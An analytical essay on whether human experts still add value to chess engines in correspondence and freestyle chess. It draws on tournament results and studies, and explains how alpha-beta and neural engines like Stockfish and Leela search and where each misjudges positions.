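Draws may hide a real difference in skill between players. In chess, a defender can often be a pawn behind and still draw. Suppose one player's choices are worth a fifth of a pawn more than another's over the whole game. If the engine can defend a position that is half a pawn worse, every game between them will be drawn, and the results won't show which player is better.

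The first possibility is less convincing. People differ greatly in experience, patience and understanding of chess, so if their contribution mattered, we would expect some to contribute more than others. World championship qualifiers might be similar to one another, but the six players in that preliminary group were not.

An advantage that never changes a result is of little use to a competitor. Showing that humans still contribute requires a kind of chess in which their contribution changes the score. Two recent experiments were designed to provide one, by changing either how draws count or where the games start.

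#### Counting some draws as better than others

Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, devised a system that divides the points for a draw according to the pieces left on the board. ChessBase India's *Recap of Day 1*, which covers an eight-game match played under this system, gives the rules. A win earns 5 points and a loss none. After a draw, the arbiter adds up each side's material, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The side with more gets 3 points and the other gets 1. If the totals are equal, each gets 2. According to a reader of Nickel's article, draws before move 31 also count as equal.

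Rutar, quoted in ChessBase's *Surya Ganguly and Sam Shankland to play match with unique scoring system*, argues that complaints about boring draws persist and that a different scoring system would make the games more interesting. In correspondence chess, such a system might also separate players who would otherwise tie.

The first test in high-level correspondence chess began on 15 November 2025, with 13 players, ten of them correspondence grandmasters, and 78 games. Rutar gave $2,000 for prizes. The special scores break ties. Nickel, who set up the event's website, says about 98% of games in many tournaments are now drawn. At that rate, only one or two of the 78 games would have a winner, and ordinary scoring would barely separate the players. He expected the first results to take months.

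One commenter on his article pointed out that the side with more material is sometimes the side in trouble, and predicted that players would stop making sacrifices. Another expected people to play on in dead-drawn positions to win back a pawn. Rutar replied that correspondence players would behave rationally and, for example, agree to a 3:1 draw in an ending with a rook against a knight instead of making fifty pointless moves. He also expects the system to make White's first-move advantage more valuable, so that a 2:2 draw will be a success for Black.

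A standard engine is built to win, and failing that to draw. It gives about the same evaluation, 0.00, to a drawn ending a pawn ahead and a drawn ending a pawn behind, although under Rutar's system one is worth three times as much as the other. A person who knows this can steer the engine towards the better kind of draw. If the same few players collect most of the 3-point draws, this will show that people can still steer an engine towards a goal it wasn't built for, but not that they improve its ordinary chess. A programmer could probably remove the advantage by adding Rutar's points to the evaluation.

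#### Starting from unequal positions

The other experiment keeps the usual scoring but changes the openings. ICCF has started an event for players rated around 2500 in which games begin from deliberately unbalanced positions, as in TCEC, an engine championship. Harvey Williamson, a player in the ICCF event, wrote in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) that it was nice to be in a tournament where "99% of the games will not be draws".

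If that prediction is right, the openings are too unbalanced to reveal much. Suppose two equally strong players play the same opening twice, once with each colour. The side with the better position wins with probability p and otherwise draws. The players finish the pair level if both games are won or both are drawn. One of them comes out ahead only if exactly one game is won, and the chance of that is

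2p(1 - p)

With p = 0.01, as in ordinary correspondence chess, one player comes out ahead in about 2% of pairs. The figure is also about 2% with p = 0.99, because whoever has the better side of the opening now wins nearly every game instead of drawing it. With p = 0.5, one player comes out ahead in half of the pairs.

The most useful openings are therefore those close to the border between a win and a draw, where a slightly better move by the attacker or the defender can change the result. If expert judgement still improves an engine's play, the improvement should appear in these openings first. A single tournament could not prove this, because every entrant is again a centaur. But if the same people kept winning from the better side and drawing from the worse one, it would be hard to argue that the human makes no difference.

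### Can a human make the engine worse?

Some sceptics go further and argue that the human partner does harm. A person who overrules a much stronger engine will usually be wrong. This is consistent with the experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled, in which teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human.

A short calculation shows why this becomes more likely as engines improve. Let e be the share of positions in which the engine's move is a mistake. Let s be the chance that the person corrects such a mistake, and t the chance that the person replaces a good move with a bad one. If all mistakes cost the same, overruling pays only when

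e × s > (1 - e) × t

which means that s/t must be greater than (1 - e)/e.

If the engine errs in one position out of ten, a person must be more than nine times as likely to correct a bad move as to spoil a good one to improve on its play. If it errs in one position out of a thousand, the ratio rises to 999. So someone who helped a weak engine can harm a strong one without getting worse at chess. A player could still help by overruling the engine only in one well-understood type of position, which might keep the chance of spoiling a good move close to zero.

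The 33rd final fits poorly with the claim that humans do harm. If the finalists had often overruled their engines and been wrong, some of them would have lost, and none did. They may never have overruled them, but more likely, as Uri Blass suggested in Uski's thread, they checked every move with Stockfish before sending it. He thought they might still choose moves Stockfish had not suggested, as long as it did not rate them as mistakes. Most positions have several drawing moves, and a person can choose among them without affecting the result.

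Checking every move with an engine protects a player from bad ideas. But a player who only makes moves the engine rates well can't play the good moves it underrates, and those are the moves where a human could improve on it. A careful correspondence player is therefore likely to add little to the engine's play without making it worse.

In correspondence chess, people mostly hurt their results by entering the wrong move, falling ill, losing interest or letting the clock run out. Blass predicted that the 33rd final might have only one win, after someone miscopied the engine's move. Williamson replied that a withdrawal could have the same effect. He was then playing in the European championship final, where one entrant had lost most of his games on time, giving many opponents a free point. Programs crash too, but a program that sends its own moves does not misread the board or confuse two games.

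Freestyle chess gives people less time to check, so overruling the engine should be riskier. Yet in the 2014 tournament that Nickel directed, centaurs scored slightly more than half against unaided engines and broke even with one of the strongest. These results suggest that the human advantage was already small then, against engines much weaker than today's, but they do not support the claim that humans generally made their teams weaker.

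### What would settle the question

A decisive test would be a match between an expert using an engine and the same engine alone. Both sides would have the same version of the engine, identical computers, the same tablebases and opening databases, and the same time for each game. The organisers would have to fix in advance how the unaided engine divides its time, and a program would enter its moves. Otherwise the expert could look useful only because the unaided engine was badly configured.

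The openings should lie near the border between a win and a draw, and each should be played twice, with colours reversed. The organisers could select them by letting the engine play itself many times and keeping positions in which the better side wins about half the games. If the aim is to test judgement during the game, the organisers should not tell the experts the openings until play begins. A separate match with free choice of openings could measure the value of preparation.

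With openings of this kind, a single result typically varies by about a quarter of a point around its average. A match would therefore need about 100 games to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50-point Elo advantage for the centaur, and about 600 games for a 20-point advantage. A world championship finalist already plays 16 games at once, so six or seven experts could play the 100-game match in the time a final takes.

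The organisers could learn more by recording every move on which the expert overruled the engine. They could then have the engine play against itself many times from each of those positions, half the time after the expert's move and half after its own. This would show which decisions helped and which did damage, even in drawn games. The test might undervalue a plan that the engine can't carry out, so the experts should also play some of the continuations themselves.

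## The case that human value moved from judging moves to managing engines

According to the third view, a person's opinion of a move stopped mattering once engines judged moves better, but someone still has to choose the engine, the computer and the openings, and decide which lines the computer should spend more time on. A match between a centaur and its own engine, on identical computers with identical openings, would leave out most of these contributions. If managing an engine is a real skill, people who have it should keep winning even if they are mediocre chess players.

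### Two amateurs with three computers

An anonymous entry called ZackS won the first PAL/CSS freestyle tournament in 2005. The team was two amateurs from New Hampshire. Zackary Stephen was a 24-year-old database administrator with a master's degree in statistics, and Steven Cramton coached football and ran a snowboarding programme at a school. Their US ratings were just under 1400 and 1685. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), their opponents included grandmasters rated 1,000 points higher. At that gap, the rating formula predicts that the weaker player will score about one point in 300 games.

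As untitled players, they had to start in the qualifier. They won it with 6 points out of 7 and the main event with 6½ out of 8, both times by a full point (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). In the last of the three knockout matches that followed, they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a colleague rated above 2600, by 2½ to 1½. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly supplying the moves, which he denied.

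Stephen and Cramton explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They relied mainly on Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, which usually ran on separate home computers. A slower third machine usually ran Junior 7, which they rarely consulted. At each move they listed candidates, usually three or fewer, based on either their own experience of similar positions or moves the engines agreed on. Each man then explored different lines with the computers. When one found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly Shredder's against Fritz's.

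They used their knowledge of how each program evaluated particular types of position to decide which evaluation to trust, and they counted this knowledge among their main strengths. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server, where the tournament took place, and he considered this his main qualification.

The third game of the final shows how much of the work ZackS did in advance. In the first game, Dobrov had found a good answer to their usual line against the Najdorf, a popular variation of the Sicilian Defence, so they switched to a backup line that Stephen had tried in hundreds of engine games. They guessed correctly that Dobrov, who rarely played the Najdorf, would choose the most common reply. On move 16 they advanced a pawn, an idea Stephen had found in a correspondence game some months earlier. Opening books rated the position as fine for Black, because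 White usually retreated a bishop instead. By then ZackS had two minutes more than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes.

They also made some decisions that look like ordinary chess judgement. On move 23 nearly all the engines recommended a pawn move, but Stephen and Cramton moved their queen because they thought Black would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance in the centre. A few moves later Fritz still rated Black's position as slightly better, but by move 34 almost any engine would show White winning. ChessBase reported that in the quarter-final they played a rook move when the spectators' engines all recommended a different one, and made the recommended move three moves later, when it was much stronger.

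ZackS therefore fits the third view only in part. The two men managed their engines well, but they also proposed moves and decided between programs that disagreed, and Cramton insisted that they could sometimes play surprisingly good chess without engines. In very complicated positions, however, they ran out of time to compare lines, and in one quarter-final game they chose a bishop move that probably left them in a losing position.

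### What one tournament can show

Kasparov drew a general lesson from the result. He wrote that weak players who work well with their machine can beat a powerful computer playing by itself. He found it more remarkable that they can also beat strong players who have a machine but work with it less well.

ZackS proved that a freestyle team could win without a strong chess player. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole run, since they scored 12½ out of 15 before the knockout matches, although a single decisive game settled the final. But Kasparov inferred from their win that their process was better. Nobody recorded how the grandmasters' teams chose their moves, so we can't tell whether ZackS won by comparing engines, by preparing openings, or because their opponents were still learning a new kind of chess.

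Their later results suggest that the advantage was partly temporary. Nickel wrote in *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the pair "couldn't keep it up" despite repeated attempts. In that 2006 event, the account named Zacks came last of 76 entrants, with 1½ points out of 8. It is unclear who was using it, because Stephen was apparently playing as Elissa and Cramton had entered under another name. Elissa scored 5½ and reached the final. ChessBase reported that Cramton qualified for the eighth final in 2008, again under a new name. Both men could evidently still compete with the best freestyle teams, but they no longer finished a point ahead of everyone.

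### The same players in three kinds of chess

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) provides broader evidence, comparing how the same people performed across many conventional, centaur and engine chess tournaments. In engine tournaments, the program plays every move, and people only select it, tune it and prepare its openings.

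The researchers identified 112 FIDE members who had played in official centaur and engine tournaments up to 2017, then collected those players' conventional tournament games since 2000. The players came from 39 national federations and had an average rating slightly above 1800, while their engines averaged 3155. In the main analysis, the researchers estimated how a player's ordinary chess rating affected the chances of winning or losing instead of drawing, after adjusting for factors such as the opponent's rating, the colour of the pieces and the time limit.

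| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of draws | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Chance of winning, with a chess rating 183 points higher | 22 percentage points higher | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Chance of losing, with a chess rating 183 points higher | 16 percentage points lower | About 2 percentage points lower | No detectable change |

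A rating gap of 183 points, one standard deviation in this sample, made a large difference in conventional chess and almost none when players used engines. In centaur games, higher-rated players still lost slightly less often, and players won slightly less often against higher-rated opponents. Krakowski and colleagues call the effect negligible, and it is negligible compared with the effect in conventional chess.

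The researchers used Stockfish 10 to identify unusually good and unusually bad moves. The bad moves were only 16% as frequent in centaur games as in conventional ones, and the good moves were 42% as frequent. With engines to catch their blunders, weaker players no longer lost in the way they used to.

The engine's rating did not predict results either. Krakowski and colleagues argue that engines can't give anyone a lasting advantage, because the best ones are free or cost about $60, and developers soon copy each other's improvements. A player's record in earlier tournaments of the same kind did predict results. In centaur games, a record one standard deviation better was associated with a 7.6-percentage-point higher chance of winning. In engine games, a better record was associated with fewer losses. The number of games a player had played in these formats made no difference, so experience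 alone does not explain the pattern.

As a check, the researchers counted how many different engines each player had used. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. This seems to conflict with Ljubičić's advice to stay with one engine and learn its weaknesses, although players who try many engines may lose less because they are keener.

### What the persistent differences measure

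These results are the best evidence for the third view, because they show that some people kept doing better than others when everyone had an engine, and that chess strength was not the reason. But they don't show that the advantage came from the person, because the analysis did not adjust for the power of each player's computer or the quality of their opening book. Someone who did well in March because of a 16-core machine would probably still have that machine in June.

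Nobody intervenes during games in the engine tournaments, so any lasting difference between entrants must come from what they set up beforehand. That supports the claim that setup matters, but it is not evidence of people and engines working together during play. The result is also fragile. If 77% of the 122 games were drawn, only about 28 had a winner, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added engine ratings to their analysis, which were available for only 74 games.

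Krakowski and colleagues also describe the new skill as unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. The evidence that the two are unrelated is reasonable in centaur chess. The evidence for a negative relation comes from 84 observations in engine chess and is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.063). That analysis compared each player's results at different times, so at most it suggests that players' engine results slipped when their own ratings rose, not that strong chess players manage engines badly.

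The winners' backgrounds fit the third view better. The researchers traced 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments, and ten of those 12 had studied computing or data science and worked in those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, averaging 1994. That is far below grandmaster level but above the sample's average, so the winners were hardly novices. Freestyle chess attracted many people who worked in computing, so it would help to know how many of the losers did too.

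Krakowski and colleagues searched extensively but found no source that explained how humans add value in engine tournaments. They suggest that players kept their settings secret, and give this as a reason the skill would be hard for rivals to copy. But a secret setting is easy to copy once it leaks, unlike a skill that takes years to learn, and the data cannot distinguish between the two.

The study also didn't include a baseline engine with standard settings and no human manager. It compared engine managers only with one another, so it could show that some were better than others, but not that any of them improved on the engine. Its data end in 2017, before neural engines became widely available.

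### The orchestration thesis

In their September 2026 mapping of chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi give the third view its most general form. They argue that as engines improve, the human contribution can move to a different level instead of disappearing. They describe a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between decisions where adding a person helps and decisions where the stronger partner does at least as well alone. Even when overruling an engine's moves does more harm than good, a person may be useful in setting objectives, choosing tools and coordinating several engines.

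The idea that human value moved from judging moves to managing engines is a sensible way to frame the history, but it adds little new evidence. For chess, Ciancarini and Pareschi rely on Kasparov's account of the 2005 tournament and on Krakowski and colleagues, neither of which compares a managed engine with the same engine left alone. The other studies they mapped don't fill this gap, because so few tested synergy. Ciancarini and Pareschi also acknowledge that they developed the distinction between augmentation and synergy after classifying the studies, and did not apply it across them. The two chess sources only cover the period up to 2017, so even if human value did move towards managing engines, it may have moved again since.

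### One good choice, or continuing skill?

Sometimes a manager's only contribution is choosing the engine. According to Nickel's *Freestyle tournament*, Vigi Varkey, who dominated the main stage of the second freestyle tournament, ran Rybka on an ordinary 3.2 GHz Pentium and never intervened. Rybka was an excellent choice, but anyone could copy it. In the final a few weeks later, Varkey met at least three other teams that used Rybka. He had switched to a version that ran 30 to 40% faster on suitable computers, but this did not help because his opponents had prepared for him (ChessBase's *$16,000 up for grabs in computer-assisted play* (2006)).

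More management is not always better either. A Czech team called Equidistance entered the same tournament with four players and six computers, and coordinating them put the team in constant danger of running out of time.

Rivals can copy a process as well as an engine. Stephen and Cramton published their method and all their games within days of winning. Much of the method is already close to a computer program: collect the engines' candidate moves, extend each line, and compare the evaluations. A program can certainly collect moves and extend lines faster than two people could, but whether it can also choose well when the engines disagree is a separate question.

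Their preparation for Dobrov would be harder to automate because it depended on guessing what a particular person would do. This part of a manager's work may stay useful longest against human opponents with habits. It no longer seems to change results in top correspondence chess, where ten players shared the 33rd title.

A better experiment would separate what people do before the game from what they do during it. It would need three versions of the same engine, all on the same hardware and against the same opponents. Let D be the score with default settings and a standard opening book, S the score with an expert's settings and openings but nobody intervening, and T the score with the expert also directing the analysis during play. Then

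value of setup = S - D

value of directing = T - S

If the scores were 50%, 56% and 56%, the expert would have added six percentage points, all of them before the first move. Someone comparing T with D would call this synergy, while someone comparing T with S would say the human added nothing. This choice of baseline may explain much of the disagreement between the second and third views.

The organisers could then give the expert's settings and opening files to a novice. If the novice did equally well, the expert's advantage would come from the settings and files, however much skill had gone into making them. The organisers could also turn the expert's routine into a script and run it on the same computer. If the expert still outperformed the script, that would be good evidence of a skill that nobody has yet automated.

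Testing whether the skill lasts would require the same experts to compete through several generations of engines and publish their settings after each event. A lead that came from one good setup would disappear once others copied it, but experts who kept finding a new advantage after each release would have a lasting skill. Rajlich's team may be an example, since it won in freestyle chess in 2006 and, as Nickel reported, became the first to regain the title a year later. But Rajlich had written Rybka himself, which gave his team an advantage that rivals couldn't copy.

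## How the two kinds of chess engine work, and where each goes wrong

A referee who chooses between two engines' moves can gain points only when the engines make their mistakes in different positions. If one engine is right almost every time they differ, the referee might as well always follow it. Engines built in different ways seem the most likely to have different weaknesses, and since 2017 the strongest chess programs have come in two designs. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which examines tens of millions of positions a second on a large computer. AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, examine far fewer positions and use a large neural network to choose which ones.

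### Alpha-beta search

An alpha-beta engine assumes that each player will choose their best move. Suppose White can play A or B, Black has three replies to each, and the engine evaluates the position after each reply from White's point of view.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| B | -0.2 | Not examined | Not examined | -0.2 at most |

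The engine starts with A, which is worth +0.3 because Black would choose the reply that is worst for White. The first reply to B gives -0.2, so B is worth at most -0.2, whatever the other two replies are worth. White already has +0.3 from A, so the engine skips those two replies. This is called a cut-off. The engine has evaluated four positions instead of six and reached the same answer as a full search.

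The saving depends on the order in which the engine tries moves. If it had started with B and found the -0.2 reply last, it would have evaluated all six positions. In general, if every position offers b moves and the engine looks d plies ahead, a full search ends in b^d positions. If the engine always tries the best move first, it needs only about b^(d/2), because a single good reply is enough to reject a bad move. With 35 moves per position, typical for chess, a full search of six plies ends in about 1.8 billion positions. Perfect ordering reduces this to 2 × 35³ - 1, or about 86,000, so the engine can search about twice as deep with the same effort. Real engines approximate this ordering by searching to a shallow depth first and using the results to order the moves for the next, deeper search.

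Stockfish also takes shortcuts that, unlike a cut-off, can change its answer. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes two of them. With late move reductions, the engine searches moves far down its list less deeply, on the assumption that the good ones came first. With futility pruning, it drops a line if the evaluation is already far below what the player can get elsewhere. When Stockfish reports a depth of 30 plies, it has searched promising lines further than that and unpromising ones less far. It is most likely to miss moves that lose material at first and gain an advantage much later. Extra time eventually corrects the error, because the pruning no longer applies once the search is deep enough.

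At the end of each line, the engine scores the position. Until 2020, Stockfish calculated this score from handwritten features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. These features are reliable only in quiet positions, so the engine first plays out any pending captures.

### The neural engine

For any position, AlphaZero's network produces a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, in effect an estimate of how likely a long search is to choose it. The value estimates the game's result on a scale from -1 to +1. The policy plays well even without a search. According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a program using only the policy of a Leela network reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess. That is below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

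The search builds its tree one position at a time. It follows moves down from the current position until it reaches one that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the average for every move along the path. Then it starts again from the top. At each step down, it takes the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability under the policy, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of tries across all moves in that position. The number c sets how much the search explores, and in AlphaZero it grows slowly as the search goes on.

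For example, suppose c is 2 and the search has tried two moves 100 times between them.

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 90 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

The search tries B next because it has tried B so few times, even though A has the better average and the higher probability. If B's average stays at 0.25, seven more tries bring its score down to 0.480, just below A's 0.482, and the search returns to A. If those tries uncover a strong continuation, B's average rises and the search stays with B. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

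Averaging makes this engine react differently from Stockfish to a single surprising position. Suppose a move allows ten replies, nine of which leave White at +0.8 while the tenth loses at once, for -1. Alpha-beta values the move at -1. A neural engine that has tried each reply once has an average of +0.62, which falls towards -1 only as the search keeps returning to the losing line, so the engine can be slow to detect a trap. But if the -1 is a mistake by the network, alpha-beta passes it straight up the tree, while averaging dilutes it. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is why AlphaZero could use a neural network whose evaluations contain occasional large errors.

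### AlphaZero's matches with Stockfish

Stockfish's supporters had good reasons to distrust AlphaZero's 64-36 win in 2017. Both engines had exactly one minute per move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that this disabled the code that decides when a position needs extra time. He added that the version of Stockfish was a year old, that it ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested, and that its hash table, the memory where an engine stores positions it has already analysed, was far too small. Stockfish had one gigabyte for 64 threads. (Romstad's full statement is in Doggers, *AlphaZero Chess*.)

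The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quotes the AI researcher Jose Camacho Collados, who also found the time limit odd because almost all human and engine competitions give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had something like his laptop. He was wrong about the laptop, since few laptops can run the 64 threads Stockfish used, but the two programs did use very different hardware.

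Most of these objections don't apply to the second match. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports 1,000 games played in early 2018, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading engine tournament. It also had a 32-gigabyte hash table and endgame tablebases, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018). AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

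That is a score of 57.5%, or a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly half the lead in the first match. Romstad had predicted that normal conditions would produce more draws, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. He had also called the first result "not particularly meaningful", but the winner of that match did turn out to be the stronger program.

AlphaZero won further matches against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. Stockfish won a substantial number of games as White with the book's help, though AlphaZero also lost a few games because it chose its opening moves with some randomness to avoid repetition. AlphaZero still won more games than it lost with a tenth of Stockfish's time, when it searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions. According to chess24, it fell behind when it had only a thirtieth of the time, and it struggled as Black in openings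 taken from TCEC.

No match could settle the hardware objection, because no computer lets both programs play at their best. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and can't use the specialised chips that DeepMind designed AlphaZero for. Romstad called the comparison "apples to orangutans". He found the difference between the programs more exciting than the score, because two very different designs now both played at superhuman strength.

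### Leela, NNUE and shared training data

DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Romstad had suggested that volunteers might be able to pool enough computers to train a similar program, and the Leela project did so. In the TCEC final that ended in February 2019, Stockfish beat Leela by 10 wins to 9, with 81 draws. Leela then won two of the next three seasons. Stockfish, still using its handwritten evaluation, regained the title in 2020 by 23 wins to 16.

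Later that year, Stockfish's developers replaced the handwritten evaluation with a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu had invented the method for shogi in 2018. The inputs record where each king stands in relation to the other pieces. One move changes only a few inputs, so the engine can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. According to Maharaj and colleagues, the developers trained the first network to predict the handwritten evaluation's result after a moderately deep search. The network halved the speed of evaluation, but each evaluation now gave some of the benefit of searching further ahead.

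Stockfish beat Leela in the next TCEC final by 18 wins to 9. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who co-wrote a book on AlphaZero, covered the match in *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*. He had wondered whether the NNUE network would make Stockfish less destructive in long games. In his own test matches, he was most surprised that it defended better than the old version, since defence was not a particular strength of self-taught engines. Stockfish scored 54.5 points out of 100, only slightly more than the 53.5 it scored in the final before NNUE, but Leela had improved too.

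The two projects have since become closer. Stockfish's developers now train its networks on data from the Leela project, according to the program's documentation, so a mistaken evaluation that is common in Leela's data may carry over to Stockfish. Leela's earlier networks, like AlphaZero's, built up a picture of the board from neighbouring squares. Its developers replaced them with transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer can relate any two squares directly, which suits chess because a bishop can attack from the opposite corner. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports signs that a Leela network also does some looking ahead of its own, representing future moves internally before any search begins.

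### What the TCEC results measure

Each TCEC season ends with a 100-game match called the superfinal. The organisers impose the openings, and the engines play each one twice with colours reversed. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that the openings Jeroen Noomen chose for the 2024-25 superfinal left the engines almost no freedom to pick a variation. The results below come from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, and the Elo leads are calculated from the scores.

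| Season | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses | Stockfish's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018-19) | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 | 3 |
| 19 (2020) | Leela | 18 | 73 | 9 | 31 |
| 25 (2023) | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 14 |
| 27 (2024-25) | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 | 60 |
| 28 (2025) | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 53 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 63 |

Draws fell from 81% to 36% even though the engines were getting stronger, most likely because the openings became more unbalanced, so the side with the better position won more often. Many of these wins cancel out, with each engine winning one of the two games played from the same opening. The counts in *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) imply that this happened in 16 of the 50 openings and that both games were drawn in another ten. Of the remaining 24 pairs, Stockfish won 19 and Leela won five.

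Leela lost one game because it ran out of time while shuffling its pieces in a drawn position. Stockfish won the other game of that pair, so it would have finished ahead in the pair even if that game had been drawn. Stockfish was clearly the stronger engine under these conditions, but Leela did better from five of the starting positions.

In 2026 Leela missed the superfinal, finishing third in the qualifying division behind Stockfish and Reckless, a newcomer with the same basic design as Stockfish. It scored 50% against Stockfish there, but over only a few games. In the semifinals of another engine championship in January 2026, Leela had 23 points from 52 games when Stockfish had 30, according to standings that Jouni Uski posted in *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*. He added that Leela needed eight graphics cards costing about €20,000 to match Stockfish on a €500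 processor. The comparison is rough, but it matters to anyone thinking of refereeing between the two engines at home, where Leela is likely to be much weaker than in these tournaments.

### Fortresses and blocked positions

In a fortress, the side with less material has an arrangement that the other side cannot break down. Engines have trouble with fortresses because an extra queen or rook usually wins, and the defender only moves back and forth, so the search finds no line in which the advantage disappears. The search finds the draw only when it reaches far enough ahead for the fifty-move rule to apply, which can be up to 100 plies away.

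The physicist Roger Penrose published an extreme example. Chessqueen (2023), in *Can the world correspondence champion beat Stockfish*, gives the position:

- White: king on e2; pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6.
- Black: king on a6; queen on a5; rooks on a4 and b5; bishops on e5, f4 and g3; pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5.

Black is ahead by 33 points of material to 4. But the pawns lock Black's queen, rooks and king into a corner, and only the three bishops can move. All three stay on dark squares, so they can't attack White's pawns, which all stand on light squares. White can also keep the king safe from them by moving it diagonally from one light square to another. White only has to avoid taking either rook, which would let the black queen out. A person can work this out in a few minutes without calculating long variations.

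Chessqueen wrote that engines would show Black winning easily, but included no engine output, so the post is not evidence about Stockfish then or now. Uri Blass replied in the same thread that the position had little practical importance. He accepted that Stockfish could blunder in some positions, but did not believe a person could reach one in a real game.

Fortresses do occur in games between top engines, though. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) mentions two games early in the match that ended with a rook holding a fortress against a queen. In one, Stockfish evaluated the position as a win for a while. Leela made a similar mistake in 2025, in game 91 of Season 28. The centre and one wing were blocked, and when Leela opened a file on move 103, Stockfish's evaluation dropped towards a draw. Leela's stayed high until the fifty-move rule ended the game.

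So recent versions of both engines still misjudge such positions. This does not necessarily change the result, because a side that can't break through still draws. It matters earlier, when an engine gives up a real winning chance to reach a fortress it evaluates as a win. Tablebases now prevent this when seven or fewer pieces remain, but not in crowded positions like Penrose's.

### Manoeuvres beyond the horizon

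The older Stockfish was weakest when an advantage took many moves to appear. Grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Doggers that in most of AlphaZero's wins in the 2017 games, Stockfish's evaluation stayed level for about 20 moves and then quickly collapsed.

Sadler describes a typical case in *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Playing White in a 2018 game, AlphaZero pushed its h-pawn on move 12, exchanged knights and then advanced its a-pawn on move 15. The idea was to bring a rook to the third rank and swing it sideways. None of Sadler's own engines rated the plan highly, and it took him some time to understand it. Stockfish replied with a queen move that he considered unnatural.

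NNUE corrected some of this weakness. For *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Dominik Klein tested several versions of Stockfish on two positions from an AlphaZero win that Stockfish 8 had misjudged. Stockfish 11, the last release without NNUE, evaluated one of them at +0.25, while Stockfish 14 evaluated it at +1.12, much closer to what happened in the game. Two positions from one game are a tiny sample, and Klein chose them because the old version had failed on them. But NNUE should help most in positions like these, where one side already has an advantage but the search doesn't reach far enough ahead to find the gain in material.

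By 2020 Stockfish could even win by patient manoeuvring. In game 60 of that year's superfinal, it kept a bind on Leela's position for well over 100 moves, while the evaluation stayed near +1.1. On move 143 it left a pawn undefended. Leela, the neural engine, missed the danger just ahead and took the pawn with a rook, which could then no longer return to defend the back rank. Seven moves later, Stockfish sacrificed its queen and went on to promote a pawn.

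### Tactics that the policy ranks too low

Leela's mistake in that game is typical of a neural engine, and the selection rule helps explain it. Suppose that in the earlier example the policy gives B a probability of just 0.01, and that B starts with a sacrifice, so its first evaluation is -0.4. If A's average stays at 0.30, the search will not try B a second time until it has made about 5,200 tries in total, or a third time until about 11,500. The search could therefore take a very long time to find a winning idea ten moves deep. Alpha-beta would also delay B, but it would look at B again each time it deepened the search.

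Maharaj and colleagues tested both engines on Plaskett's puzzle, a famous endgame composition by Gijs van Breukelen. When English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in 1987, only former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White starts with a knight check and two moves later lets Black's king take the knight, although White is already behind in material. In the corrected version, this leads to a forced mate in 15.

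Stockfish 14 took 24 minutes on an ordinary computer to find the mate in the corrected version. The mate is about 30 plies deep, but Stockfish had to reach a nominal depth of 37, probably because it searched the sacrifice less deeply than other moves. In the original version, the winning move was still not among its top five after more than a minute.

Leela did not find the mate, even after examining 60 million positions. Its policy gave the winning check a probability of 7.4%, compared with 15.8% for a knight capture. The search then spent 92.5% of its effort on the capture and 7.4% on the check. Once the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions, about a hundredth of what Stockfish needed from the same position.

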